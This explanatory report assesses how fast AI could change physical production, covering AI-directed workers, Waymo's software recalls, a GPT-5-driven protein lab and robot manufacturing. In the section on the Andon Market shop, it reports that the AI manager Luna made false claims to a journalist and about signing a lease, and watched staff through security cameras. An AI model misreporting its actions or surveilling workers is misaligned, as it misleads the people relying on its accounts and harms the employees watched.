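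These cases show that people can do a great deal of manual work with little or no touch, which is strong evidence against the claim that robots need touch to do useful manual work. They are much weaker evidence about speed. People with numb fingers are slower and clumsier, and so are remote operators. The wearer of a split hook can also feel some of the force through the cable and has a lifetime of experience with objects. A robot may therefore be able to load a bearing without touch, but touch may still be important for doing it in 15 seconds.

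The teleoperation evidence is also limited because few of the recorded tasks involve tools or much force, as Binder acknowledges. Binder answers that a factory wouldn't use a general-purpose hand for those jobs anyway. Engineers can mount a screwdriver directly on the arm, and automatic screwdriving stations already detect a badly started screw from the turning force. Engineers can also redesign a product so that its parts slide into place on guide pins, so the machine doesn't have to feel for the right position.

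These substitutes make touch less important in a new factory than in an old one. A repair robot in an existing building may have to reach behind a panel and connect a plug it can't see, and neither a camera nor a redesigned product will help. Binder concedes that automation may lag longest in such work and in threading flexible cables through machinery. He guesses that today's machines couldn't do a few per cent of the tasks in physical production, even with AGI controlling them. People would have to do those jobs for a while, with an AI telling them how.

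## Acting through people and machines already in place

If an AI can tell people how to do the few jobs that machines can't, it can also tell them how to do the rest. The world already has billions of workers, along with the factories, vehicles and tools they use. An AI that directs them can start to affect the physical world as soon as it can send instructions, without waiting for anyone to build robots.

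Forethought expects AI-directed human labour to be the first stage of an industrial explosion. Manual workers might wear cameras and microphones, perhaps just the ones in their phones, so an AI could watch what they do and advise each of them in real time. The AI could also use the recordings to improve how whole factories run. It could coordinate large projects by tracking everyone on them and adjusting the plan as they work.

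### The tenfold estimate

Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold, though it calls its analysis a rough research note. The estimate multiplies three factors:

| Factor | Increase | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average |
| Better-run organisations | 3 times | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
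| More manual workers | 2 times | A guess at how many people would leave cognitive work for manual work |

The product is 12, which Forethought rounds down to 10. Forethought doesn't say how long the increase would take. A tenfold increase would mean growth of 58% a year if it took five years, or 26% a year if it took ten. Growth from this source would then stop, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

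The evidence for the first factor is mixed. Forethought points out that American labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour, but the top of that range is only a third above the middle, and wages also depend on the city and the danger of the job. The studies of workers within one firm are better evidence, since colleagues usually share equipment and managers. Even so, a worker who loads a cutting machine can't go faster than the machine cuts. But an AI might help people do better than today's best workers, which would raise the factor.

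The second factor partly overlaps with the first, because top firms are likely to have better workers as well as better managers. If their workers are 1.5 times as productive as average, only a factor of 2 remains for everything else. Some of that probably comes from newer machines, which an AI can't give to other firms by sending instructions.

The third factor assumes that the new manual workers would have machines and buildings to work with. Economists often assume that, with a fixed stock of both, output rises with the amount of labour to the power of about 0.6. Twice as many workers, each twice as productive, amount to four times as much labour, which raises output by a factor of 4^0.6, or about 2.3. Multiplying that by 3 for better organisation gives about 7, and multiplying it by 2 instead gives between 4 and 5.

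A factory that runs one shift a day could do better than this by putting its new workers on a night shift with the same machines. But it would need more electricity, and a power station that already runs around the clock has no shift to add. Until people built more equipment, output therefore seems more likely to rise four- to sevenfold than tenfold.

### A shop with an AI manager

There is little direct evidence on how well AI manages people. Andon Labs, an AI research company, tests AI agents by giving them real businesses to run. According to Pirate Wires, it opened a San Francisco shop called Andon Market on 1 April 2026 under an AI manager, Luna, which hired three people. Fortune (2026) describes how the lead agent at an Andon Labs café found a barista by advertising the job, reading the applications, interviewing people by phone and making offers, all without human help.

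Thirteen days after the shop opened, Luna wrote in a post, *On Running a Real Business*, that revenue was growing and that it had agreed to sell goods on consignment and started a book club. Luna's statements aren't reliable, however. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna told a journalist the shop sold tea, which it didn't, and claimed to have signed the lease, which legally required a human notary. Luna also tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan while working through a website's list of countries.

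Luna watched its staff through the shop's security cameras. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) classed the surveillance and Luna's false statements as direct harms to people's rights. But one employee told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had, and called his boss "a damn near non-entity".

Forethought's first factor depends on an AI that guides each worker closely, and Luna apparently did very little guiding. This was only one small shop, though, and it may not have had much use for faster staff. Luna used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a stronger model might avoid many of the mistakes. The shop does show that an AI can already recruit people and keep them on, but that is much less than doubling what they produce.

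### Errands to order

An agent that needs only an hour of someone's time can use RentAHuman, a website where AI agents pay people for physical tasks. It opened in early February 2026 and soon had more than 11,000 advertisements, according to Semafor, including one that offered $30 an hour to count pigeons in Washington. An agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more.

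Other jobs went less well. Landes's *Rent-a-Human* describes a $40 request to collect a parcel from a post office. Thirty people applied, but nobody collected the parcel. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter describes looking for work on the site for two days and earning nothing.

The site seems to have had enough willing people. The harder part was probably choosing one, agreeing on the details and making sure the job got done. By mid-February more than 518,000 people had signed up, according to a WIRED report cited in Santa Cruz Works' *Rent-a-Human*. That was about 47 for every advertisement. But signing up is a weak sign of willingness, and when the site claimed 70,000 members, researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. The company has since moved on to larger trials, including a laundromat with an AI manager, according to its profile at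 the start-up investor Y Combinator.

The people an AI agent hires still work at human speed, so the agent gains mainly by ordering many errands at once. It could request an errand in each of a thousand towns and have all the results in about the time one errand takes. It could similarly send experiments to many contract laboratories at once.

### One update for a whole fleet

Machines can take new instructions faster than people can, because their operator can copy the same software to all of them. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, does this with its cars.

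On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes closed for construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, gives the dates of Waymo's response. Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day and began to install new software on 16 June. By 29 June, every affected car that could drive without a person had it. The recall covered 3,871 cars. Waymo took four weeks to prepare the fix and 13 days to install it.

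An update can be faster still if it only restricts what the cars do. After a problem with flooded roads, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its cars and changed their maps. According to a letter from NHTSA, all the affected cars had this temporary fix by 20 April 2026. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that Waymo started the formal recall four days later.

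A quick update doesn't always solve the problem. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered another closed section of freeway, south of San Francisco (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026). A year earlier, after Waymo cars drove past stopped school buses, the company had also updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025 (Insurance Journal, *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says*, 2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported five more incidents that month (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). In November 2026 the regulator began investigating whether the update had failed, since most of the violations came after it (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

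Fixes for rare faults take a long time to test on the road. Suppose a fault causes an incident once every 10 million miles. Waymo's cars drive about 6 million miles a week without a human driver, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. If an update meant to fix the fault did nothing, the fleet would still have a 5% chance of covering 30 million miles without an incident. Waymo would therefore need five weeks without an incident before it could be fairly confident that the update had helped. A fleet ten times larger would need three and a half days. Simulation can find some failures sooner, but only in situations that its designers thought to include.

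The trial therefore takes weeks, even though the update takes days. Cars that share software also share its faults, which is presumably why seven of them made the same kind of mistake on the same day.

### Cars, roads and permits

An update changes the cars Waymo has but doesn't give it any more of them. The service has still grown quickly:

| Measure | Earlier | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid rides per week | 50,000 (May 2024) | Over 500,000 |
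| Vehicles covered by a recall | 3,067 (December 2025) | 4,488 |
| Metropolitan areas served | 6 (February 2026) | 15 |

The recall figures suggest that the fleet grew by nearly half in about a year. They are only a rough guide to its size, because each recall covers only the cars with a particular fault.

Waymo's weekly rides grew much faster at first. They rose from 50,000 in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, according to Claire Yubin Oh of Sherwood News, doubling about every six and a half months. Waymo (2026) had reported more than 400,000 in February. But in mid-November 2026 the company still reported only "over half a million". FutureSearch estimates that the true figure had reached 550,000 to 700,000, and thinks Waymo is very unlikely to reach one million a week by the end of 2026, a goal that Waymo (2025) had said it was on a path to meet.

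Waymo could get more rides out of the same cars. In 2025 its passengers spent 3.8 million hours on 14 million trips, or about 16 minutes per trip. With roughly 3,800 cars and 500,000 rides a week, the average car gives about 19 rides a day and carries passengers for about five hours. Even if every car carried passengers day and night, with no time to charge or to drive to the next customer, the fleet could give less than five times as many rides.

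In the summer of 2026, however, the number of cars didn't limit Waymo in California. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analysed the state's figures for July to September. Waymo's cars drove 18% more miles than in the previous three months but gave 3% fewer rides, and the share of miles driven without a passenger rose from 41.1% to 47.9%. Waymo had kept adding cars while its passengers couldn't use freeways. Rides reached a record 1.53 million in September, after freeway trips resumed. The cars also still needed people to help them remotely about four times per 100 rides.

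To enter a new city, Waymo first has to map and test. It can go from mapping to paid rides in a few months, but takes much longer where there are no rules for robotaxis, according to Briefly's *Waymo Co-CEO outlines path to 1 million weekly trips in 2026*. Waymo says on its blog it hopes to carry its first Toronto riders in 2028.

In California, Waymo also needs approval from two agencies. On 21 November 2025, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) enlarged the area where Waymo's cars could drive (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*). Nearly nine months later, the California Public Utilities Commission approved passenger service in the larger area and a new type of vehicle (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026).

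Regulators can take permission away much faster. The DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways six days after the November incident. The ban will last until the company shows that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Waymo stopped its freeway service in other states too.

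### Why chatbots spread further

ChatGPT reached a billion active users less than four years after OpenAI launched it in November 2022, according to CTV News. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* reports that it now has more than a billion weekly users. Google's Gemini app had 950 million monthly users in July 2026 (Pichai 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*) and has since reached a billion. According to Police1, Waymo began its robotaxi service in Phoenix in 2020, two years before ChatGPT launched. It has since reached half a million rides a week.

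The two services grew at similar rates for a while. In August 2025 ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, said it was on track for 700 million weekly users, four times as many as a year earlier (quoted in Willison 2025). At that rate, its users were doubling every six months, only slightly faster than Waymo's rides. But ChatGPT kept growing rapidly until it had hundreds of millions of users, while Waymo's growth slowed at around half a million rides a week.

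To give a billion rides a week, Waymo would need to grow about 2,000-fold, or 11 doublings. That would take six years at its rate of ride growth up to March 2026, or 20 years at its rate of fleet growth over the past year.

ChatGPT could spread quickly because most of its users already had a phone or a computer. OpenAI needed more servers, but it didn't have to make a new device for each person. Waymo has to obtain every car and fit it with sensors and computers at a plant in Arizona. It can't turn an ordinary taxi into a robotaxi by sending it software, because the taxi has no sensors to detect the road and no way to steer itself.

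Existing machines and workers therefore let an AI start acting physically almost at digital speed. An update can reach a fleet in days, and an instruction can reach a worker's headset in under a second. Once every suitable machine has the update and every willing worker has a headset, further growth depends on better methods or on more machines and people.

### Whether people would agree to it

Some people wouldn't want to work for an AI that records everything they do, and it would be hard for the AI to know what they would accept. A reader commenting on Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* argues that an AI might work out how to make a table without asking a carpenter, but would find it much harder to work out what pay would persuade a particular person to dig trenches. An employer can find out by offering different wages, as employers do now, and higher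 output would leave more money to compensate people for being recorded. But trying different wages takes time, and some people would refuse any wage they were likely to be offered.

Training would also cause delay. An AI can talk a former accountant through a weld, but it can't supply the steady hand that comes from practice. But if a trade took six months to learn, a million people could learn it in the same six months, provided they had enough tools and materials. Training would therefore postpone much of the gain without necessarily reducing it.

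Regulation is harder to predict. California's rules of April 2026 require 50,000 miles of testing at each phase for light driverless vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). Ten cars each driving 200 miles a day would complete a phase in 25 days, so the mileage alone isn't much of an obstacle. Opposition could cause longer delays. The Teamsters, the union that represents many American truck drivers, have asked a court to overturn the rules allowing tests of heavy driverless trucks, arguing that the state didn't study the dangers properly (Teamsters, 2026).

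Waymo answers such worries by citing its calculation that its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would over the same distance. That is a good argument for robotaxis in general, but it didn't prevent the freeway ban, because the DMV was concerned about how the cars behave in construction zones.

A government that badly wanted faster growth could relax many of these rules, and the podcast's speakers discuss whether this kind of flexibility would give authoritarian governments an advantage. But even if every regulator approved Waymo's service tomorrow, the company would still have only about 4,500 cars.

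## Laboratory experiments and whether thought can replace them

An AI can get an instruction to workers, robots or cars within seconds. But if the instruction is for something nobody has made before, someone has to find out whether it works. Quinn (2026), in *sensor-actuator bandwidth is an undertheorized crux about takeoff dynamics*, compares two ways an AI agent might do that. The agent can run a compiler, which processes a lot of code and returns detailed error messages in milliseconds, or hire a contractor to order a protein from a synthesis laboratory, which takes far longer.

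Quinn uses the comparison to explain an old disagreement about takeoff. Some people at the extreme warned that the first AGI might be seconds away from "grey goo", a hypothetical swarm of tiny machines that turn everything around them into copies of themselves. This would require the AI to improve itself extremely quickly and then get nanotechnology right the first time. If it needed long trial and error, it would have to wait for the trials.

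When each experiment depends on the one before, the total time is roughly:

development time = number of rounds × (thinking time + waiting time)

If a technology needs 100 rounds of experiments, each with a week's wait, developing it takes almost two years even when the AI thinks instantly. An AI that needed only ten rounds would finish in ten weeks. That saving comes from choosing better experiments, so faster thinking helps only if it improves those choices.

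People can therefore agree about how fast AI will improve itself but disagree about how soon it will produce a particular technology. Quinn complains that philosophers of science have no good measure of how hard different fields are. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) similarly says that forecasters have thought a lot about how capable AI might become but rarely about what it would take to build, say, a Dyson sphere (a shell of solar collectors around a star).

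### Six rounds in six months

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes a laboratory in which OpenAI's GPT-5 designed the experiments and robots belonging to Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston, carried them out. The aim was to make cell-free protein synthesis cheaper. This method makes proteins without living cells, from an extract of broken-open bacteria, DNA that encodes the protein, and a mixture of salts, sugars and other chemicals. The test protein glows green, so a machine can use the light to measure how much of it there is.

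GPT-5 planned the experiments one plastic plate at a time. Each plate held 78 mixtures, with four copies of each. Software rejected any plan the robots couldn't carry out. The robots then dispensed the liquids, kept the plates warm, usually for 20 hours, and measured the glow. GPT-5 used the results to plan the next round.

| Round | Plates | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | GPT-5 started without any earlier results |
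| 2 | 32 | It had the results of round 1 |
| 3 | 64 | Staff began adding ingredients it had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | It got internet access, analysis tools and the paper behind the previous record; staff improved the extract and DNA |
| 5 | 62 | No major change |
| 6 | 128 | Researchers graded its reasoning against experts' criteria |

The best mixture made protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698. It also yielded 27% more protein per litre.

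The laboratory tested 36,000 mixtures in six months, or about 200 a day. The coding agent in the earlier example, with its one-minute loop, runs 1,440 trials a day, so the laboratory was only about seven times slower by number of trials. But the agent can learn from each trial before it starts the next, whereas GPT-5 had only five chances in six months to use the results of one round to plan another.

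People still did much of the work. They prepared the chemicals, loaded and unloaded the machines, and wrote all the programs that controlled the robots. They bought the new ingredients that GPT-5 specified, except some enzymes that nobody sold. When GPT-5 detected large differences between the results from copies of the same mixture, staff tested the stock solutions by hand and changed several of them. The record came from 2-millilitre tubes that people filled and tested by hand.

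It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the AI's own trials, because performance jumped in round 4, when GPT-5 got better tools, a published recipe, and better extract and DNA all at once. But GPT-5 had proposed several of the ingredients that made the recipe cheap before it saw the recipe. What it had learned in training saved it some experiments, though it was far from getting the mixture right the first time. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and a newer model might need fewer rounds.

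Only two of the 480 plates in the six rounds had serious design errors. In one, GPT-5 converted units incorrectly, so every well contained two sugars but none of the other ingredients it had meant to add. A software test could have caught such a mistake in seconds, but people found this one only after the robots had run the plate.

### What automation can and can't speed up

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) identifies repeated rounds of testing as the bottleneck in much of life science, and presents autonomous laboratories as the way to remove it. Ginkgo's timetable suggests they could remove most of it, at least for this kind of experiment. Six 20-hour incubations add up to five days, about 3% of the six months. Even if the robots had processed each round in five consecutive batches, the reactions would have taken only 25 days. The rest of the time presumably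 went on preparing plates, waiting for machines, buying ingredients and improving the extract.

The last three rounds took two months, half as long as the first three. With every ingredient in stock and enough machines to process a whole round at once, the laboratory could run about one round a day and finish all six in a week, 26 times faster than it did. Faster robots would save little more time, because a round can't take less time than its reaction.

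The length of a reaction isn't completely fixed, either. Some plates spent only six hours in a shaking incubator, while others spent up to 30 because the laboratory was busy. But shortening a reaction changes the experiment, so a chemist has to check that the best mixture after six hours is still the best after 20.

Growth is harder to speed up. Algae can double in less than a day, according to *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*. At one doubling a day, a gram of algae needs 20 days to become a tonne. A laboratory that plans ahead and keeps a kilogram in stock can halve the wait, but it still needs ten days to grow the rest.

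Engineers can sometimes speed up ageing and wear. A cupboard hinge that someone opens 20 times a day will reach 200,000 openings in 27 years, but a machine that opens it every two seconds will reach that number in five days. Many chemical reactions roughly double in speed with each 10°C of warming, so three months at 55°C can simulate two years on a shelf at 25°C. These shortcuts work only if they speed up whatever would cause the failure in normal use. Five days of opening and closing won't reveal that the hinge rusts after ten years.

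Some questions have no obvious shortcut. A mouse lives for two or three years, so researchers testing whether a treatment makes mice live longer have to wait about that long. Ten such experiments in a row would take about 25 years. A blood test that predicted lifespan could cut the wait to weeks, but researchers would first have to follow a group of mice until they died to check whether the test worked.

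### How many experiments a superintelligence would need

In a 2008 essay, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people greatly underestimate how much an ideal reasoner could learn from very little data. He claimed that if it watched a falling apple through a webcam, it would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a possible explanation by the third frame.

The claim is only that it would be considering the theory. Over a fall of one metre, Newton's and Einstein's predictions differ by about a billionth of a metre, which no webcam can detect. A brilliant mind might write down both theories but would need a better instrument to choose between them. Particle physics may already be in this position. In The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, Gautam Mukunda cites Amodei's remark that physicists have plenty of theories but lack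 the accelerator data to choose between them, and that it isn't clear superintelligence would change this.

In the online material for their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say they don't expect the time physical tests take to hinder a superintelligence much. They argue partly by comparison with evolution, which works by trial and error without any thought. A mutation that helps an organism have 3% more offspring takes an average of 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. Evolution also can't plan ahead, so it has to reach every design through small steps, each useful on its own. Human engineers have surpassed it in many ways after far fewer trials, and an AI much better at design than people might need fewer still.

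They also cite the physicist Richard Feynman, who calculated in 1959 that all the books ever written would fit in a speck of dust if each bit took up 100 atoms. A modern memory card comes within a factor of about 1,000 of that density.

The comparison with evolution is good evidence that intelligence reduces the number of trials needed. We can't infer from it how far the number can fall, because people are the best engineers we have observed. Feynman's calculation is evidence for both sides. It correctly showed that such storage was possible, but learning how to manufacture it took decades of work in laboratories and factories.

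Kevin Kelly calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". In an essay on The Technium, he argues that no mind, however clever, could work out how cells age just by reading the existing literature, or design a working fusion reactor in a day by thinking about past experiments. He argues that without prototypes and failures, an intelligence "can have thoughts but not results".

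The two sides are closer than they sound. Kelly hopes AI will speed up discovery significantly, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree that it will have to test things. They disagree about how many tests it would need and how long those would take. Kelly is surely right that AI couldn't produce working fusion in a day, since nobody could build the reactor that quickly. But a reactor that worked on the second attempt instead of the twentieth would still transform the field, and Kelly's argument doesn't rule that out.

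Amodei (2024) takes a position between them in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicts that powerful AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. The AI he has in mind does the whole job of a biologist, including designing and directing experiments. He still expects three related things to hold it back: "data, the speed of the physical world, and intrinsic complexity" (quoted in Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*).

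Amodei's estimate amounts to a tenfold speed-up. Even if AI made every other step instant, progress would be ten times faster only if waiting for living things and chemical reactions now takes up no more than a tenth of the time. In Ginkgo's project, this waiting probably took less than a tenth of the time, or not much more. In a study of mouse lifespan, it takes nearly all the time, so a tenfold speed-up would have to come from doing fewer studies one after another. Asimov Press also concludes that the estimate requires much faster experiments and better data.

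Mukunda is sceptical of the estimate because cancer research needs experiments on living systems that take years to respond. Mukunda argues that intelligence might improve researchers' hit rate but couldn't remove the need for these slow experiments. A better hit rate could still speed up the research a great deal. If one treatment in 20 works and researchers test them one at a time, they need an average of 20 trials to find one that works. If AI raised the rate to one in four, they would need an average of four trials and would finish in a fifth of the time, even if each trial took as long as before.

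*dario amodei machines of loving grace*, a reply to Amodei's essay, objects from the other direction, questioning whether anyone can be confident that most of these bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided. Nobody can rule that out in general, but the few obvious ways to try each have limits that we can already see.

### Simulating the experiment

Simulation works best when people know the rules exactly. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* gives the example of AlphaZero, an AI that mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself. The rules of chess are the same in a computer as on a board, so AlphaZero didn't need to check its results in the real world.

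Physical systems vary in how much an engineer has to measure before predicting their behavior. *Small World Models*, the notes for a lecture on control engineering, explains that to predict how an object falls without friction, an engineer needs to measure only its mass. Friction may depend on the temperature and the type of floor, so the engineer has to test the real system repeatedly and adjust the model to fit.

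According to *Reticulating Splines*, from the same lecture series, nobody knows how accurate a simulator has to be, and engineers have to try things out. More detail doesn't always help. In one study of self-driving cars, a simple, inaccurate model worked as well as a more accurate one. A rough model can be enough for a car partly because the car keeps measuring its position and correcting its course, whereas a chemist who seals a plate for 20 hours can't correct anything until the end.

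A simulator can save a lot of experiments even if most of the designs that pass it fail when built. Suppose ten out of 10,000 designs work, and 90% of the good ones and 1% of the bad ones pass the simulation. Then nine good designs and about 100 bad ones pass, so engineers have to build about 109 designs instead of 10,000.

The simulator in this example is much better than chance, and one that good may be hard to make. In the first three rounds at Ginkgo, a second AI playing the part of a senior scientist criticised and scored each of GPT-5's plans. Smith and colleagues couldn't establish that the scores predicted anything. Some of the best mixtures came from plans with high scores and others from plans with low scores, and costs kept falling after the researchers stopped using the scores.

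### Running more trials at once

A laboratory that can't shorten its experiments can run more of them side by side. Suppose an oven has a million possible settings, every setting above some unknown point ruins the product, and each test takes a day. To find that point, an engineer with one oven can test the middle setting, discard half the range and repeat, which takes 20 days. With 999 ovens, the engineer can divide the range into 1,000 parts on the first day and finish on the second. This takes a tenth of the time but about 100 times as many tests. Each test uses up chemicals and plates, which, unlike software, must be bought again. Smith and colleagues report that these supplies account for most of the expense of an autonomous laboratory.

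Parallel trials help much less when the possibilities multiply. *Technology as a Search Problem* (Brian Potter, 2026) describes invention as a search through every conceivable arrangement of parts, materials and natural phenomena. To indicate how many there are, Potter cites a count of 272 named equations on Wikipedia, each describing some regularity in the world. If each pair of equations were a possible technology, there would be 36,856 to test, about as many as the mixtures Ginkgo's robots tested in six months. There would be 3.3 million groups of three, which would take the same robots 46 years to test.

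Inventors avoid most of this search by thinking first. Construction Physics' *The Invention Algorithm* finds that they almost always begin with a basic concept of how the thing will work. The physicist Charles Townes worked out the concept of the maser, the microwave forerunner of the laser, on an envelope while sitting on a park bench. Once an inventor has a concept, far fewer arrangements are worth testing. AI could produce such concepts very quickly, which may be how fast thinking saves the most experiments.

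To run many trials at once, researchers usually have to make each one small, and a small trial can give the wrong answer. Samuel Langley's aeroplane design worked as a model but failed at full size, crashing into the Potomac River in 1903. The Wright brothers also used small models, testing up to 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel, and the results helped them build an aeroplane that flew.

Ginkgo's robots had a similar problem. They tested mixtures in tiny wells, where the reaction probably gets less oxygen than in a tube. The cheapest mixture made 3.04 grams of protein per litre in tubes but 0.29 in the wells. Another made 2.77 in tubes and 0.78 in the wells. A laboratory that relied on the wells alone would have preferred the second mixture, although the well results were noisy enough that the difference might be partly chance.

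The answer may also apply only to what the researchers tested. When they used one of their best mixtures to make twelve other proteins, they detected nine, only six of them in large amounts. Each of the others might need its own rounds of experiments.

### Learning more from each trial

Better measurements can save as many trials as better ideas can. In Ginkgo's first round, the four copies of a mixture could vary by more than 40%, which left an uncertainty of about 20% in their average. After staff improved the solutions, the typical variation fell to 17%, and the uncertainty to 8.5%. Without that improvement, the robots would have needed 22 copies of each mixture instead of four to get the same precision.

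Jackson, in *Interface bound agents #3*, uses information theory to argue that sensors limit what any mind can learn, however intelligent it is. The most information a noisy sensor can deliver is:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

Here C is in bits per second, B is the sensor's bandwidth in hertz, and S/N is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. A sensor with a bandwidth of 100 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise can deliver about 1,000 bits a second. A second result, the data processing inequality, implies that analyzing a reading cannot increase the information it contains about the world.

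This limits what a mind can learn from its sensors, but not how much it already knows. Picking one of a million equally likely designs takes about 20 bits of information. A test with two possible results can supply at most one bit, so the search needs at least 20 tests. If background knowledge has already narrowed the million designs to a thousand, ten tests might be enough, and a single experiment that supplied ten bits could identify the right design. A superintelligence could therefore need very few experiments if it knew enough beforehand or had good enough instruments.

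Most real tests supply much less than one bit of information. If only one design in a thousand works, failure is expected, and a test that reports only success or failure supplies about a hundredth of a bit on average. A compiler's error message supplies far more, but a failed experiment in biology often comes with no such explanation.

In *AI for Bio Doesn’t Need More Data*, Plesa (2026) argues that biology needs new instruments for this reason. A white blood cell chasing bacteria keeps sensing and changing course, but the best way to study its state is to kill it and measure 20,000 variables once, which is like trying to understand a car chase from one very detailed photograph. Plesa says existing tools can be fast, keep the cell alive or measure many things at once, but none can do all three. An AI might well design an instrument that can do all three, but its makers would have to test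 the prototypes on living cells.

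## Building robots by the million

Once a prototype works, somebody still has to manufacture it in quantity. This matters especially for robots, because having more of them would speed up most other physical work. If software that let robots do most manual jobs existed tomorrow, developers could copy it to every suitable machine within days, but there would be very few of those machines.

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how long production would take to catch up, assuming that human engineers, managers and workers still run the factories.

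### What factories make now

The report gives production in 2025 for five kinds of robot, and how quickly it had been growing since 2022:

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

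The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026) reports that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, and that the number in use rose 9% to 5 million. At those rates, yearly installations would double in less than seven years, and the number in use would double in eight.

If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, factories would make about 75 million in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust this trend, partly because it is much easier to go from a few hundred robots to a few thousand than from 500,000 to a million. Also, most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or publicity, and growth in that market is weak evidence of demand for robots that can do a job. But manufacturers have hardly begun to invest in automated production lines, so growth could stay fast if the robots became useful. The quadruped trend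 is more reliable because customers already use these machines for inspection and security.

### Why the counts differ

Estimates of humanoid shipments in 2025 vary a good deal. The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives 16,000, the same total as Denain and Rivière. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) cites a count of 14,400 for Chinese makers, roughly 80% of the world total, which implies about 18,000 worldwide. City News Service puts China's shipments alone at about 18,000.

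Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a humanoid. AgiBot, the largest maker, includes robots with a human-like torso on wheels. Its rival Unitree objects, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026), and would come first if only robots with legs counted. Researchers may also differ over whether to count robots that never leave the company that made them. Counterpoint gave Tesla nearly 5% of installations in 2025, according to Robotics & Automation News (2026). That is almost 800 robots, though Tesla doesn't plan to deliver any to outside customers until 2027.

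For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint counted over 22,000 humanoids and Smart Analytics Global about 19,100 (WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026)). For the whole year, Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 and Smart Analytics Global around 60,000. A gap of 20% or even 40% between such counts hardly affects a forecast, because the industry currently grows by 40% in about four months.

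The growth rate matters more, and it seems to be slowing. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) reports that Counterpoint counted over 38,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first nine months of the year, including over 16,000 in the third quarter. The first two quarters averaged about 11,000. If growth was steady, quarterly shipments were doubling about every eight months rather than every six.

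Few of these robots work in factories. In Counterpoint Research's figures for the first half of 2026, manufacturing took 13% of shipments and logistics 5%, while entertainment, data collection and research together took over 60% (*Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026)). Smart Analytics Global says industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70%, but "commercial" could well include entertainment, such as greeting visitors at a theme park.

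### What happened when demand jumped

A robot that could replace a manual worker at a fraction of the cost would face almost unlimited demand. To see how manufacturers might respond, Denain and Rivière looked at earlier cases in which a war suddenly increased demand for a complex product. They compared how much production multiplied each year before and after the shock. The last column divides one by the other:

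| Case | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small camera-guided drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

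From these they take a range of 1.4 to 2.2, which leaves out the rubber and drone cases. Rubber grew fastest, but the industry took four years to build from almost nothing, even with huge government spending. The drone case is encouraging because production passed 2 million a year after starting in small workshops with no proper factories.

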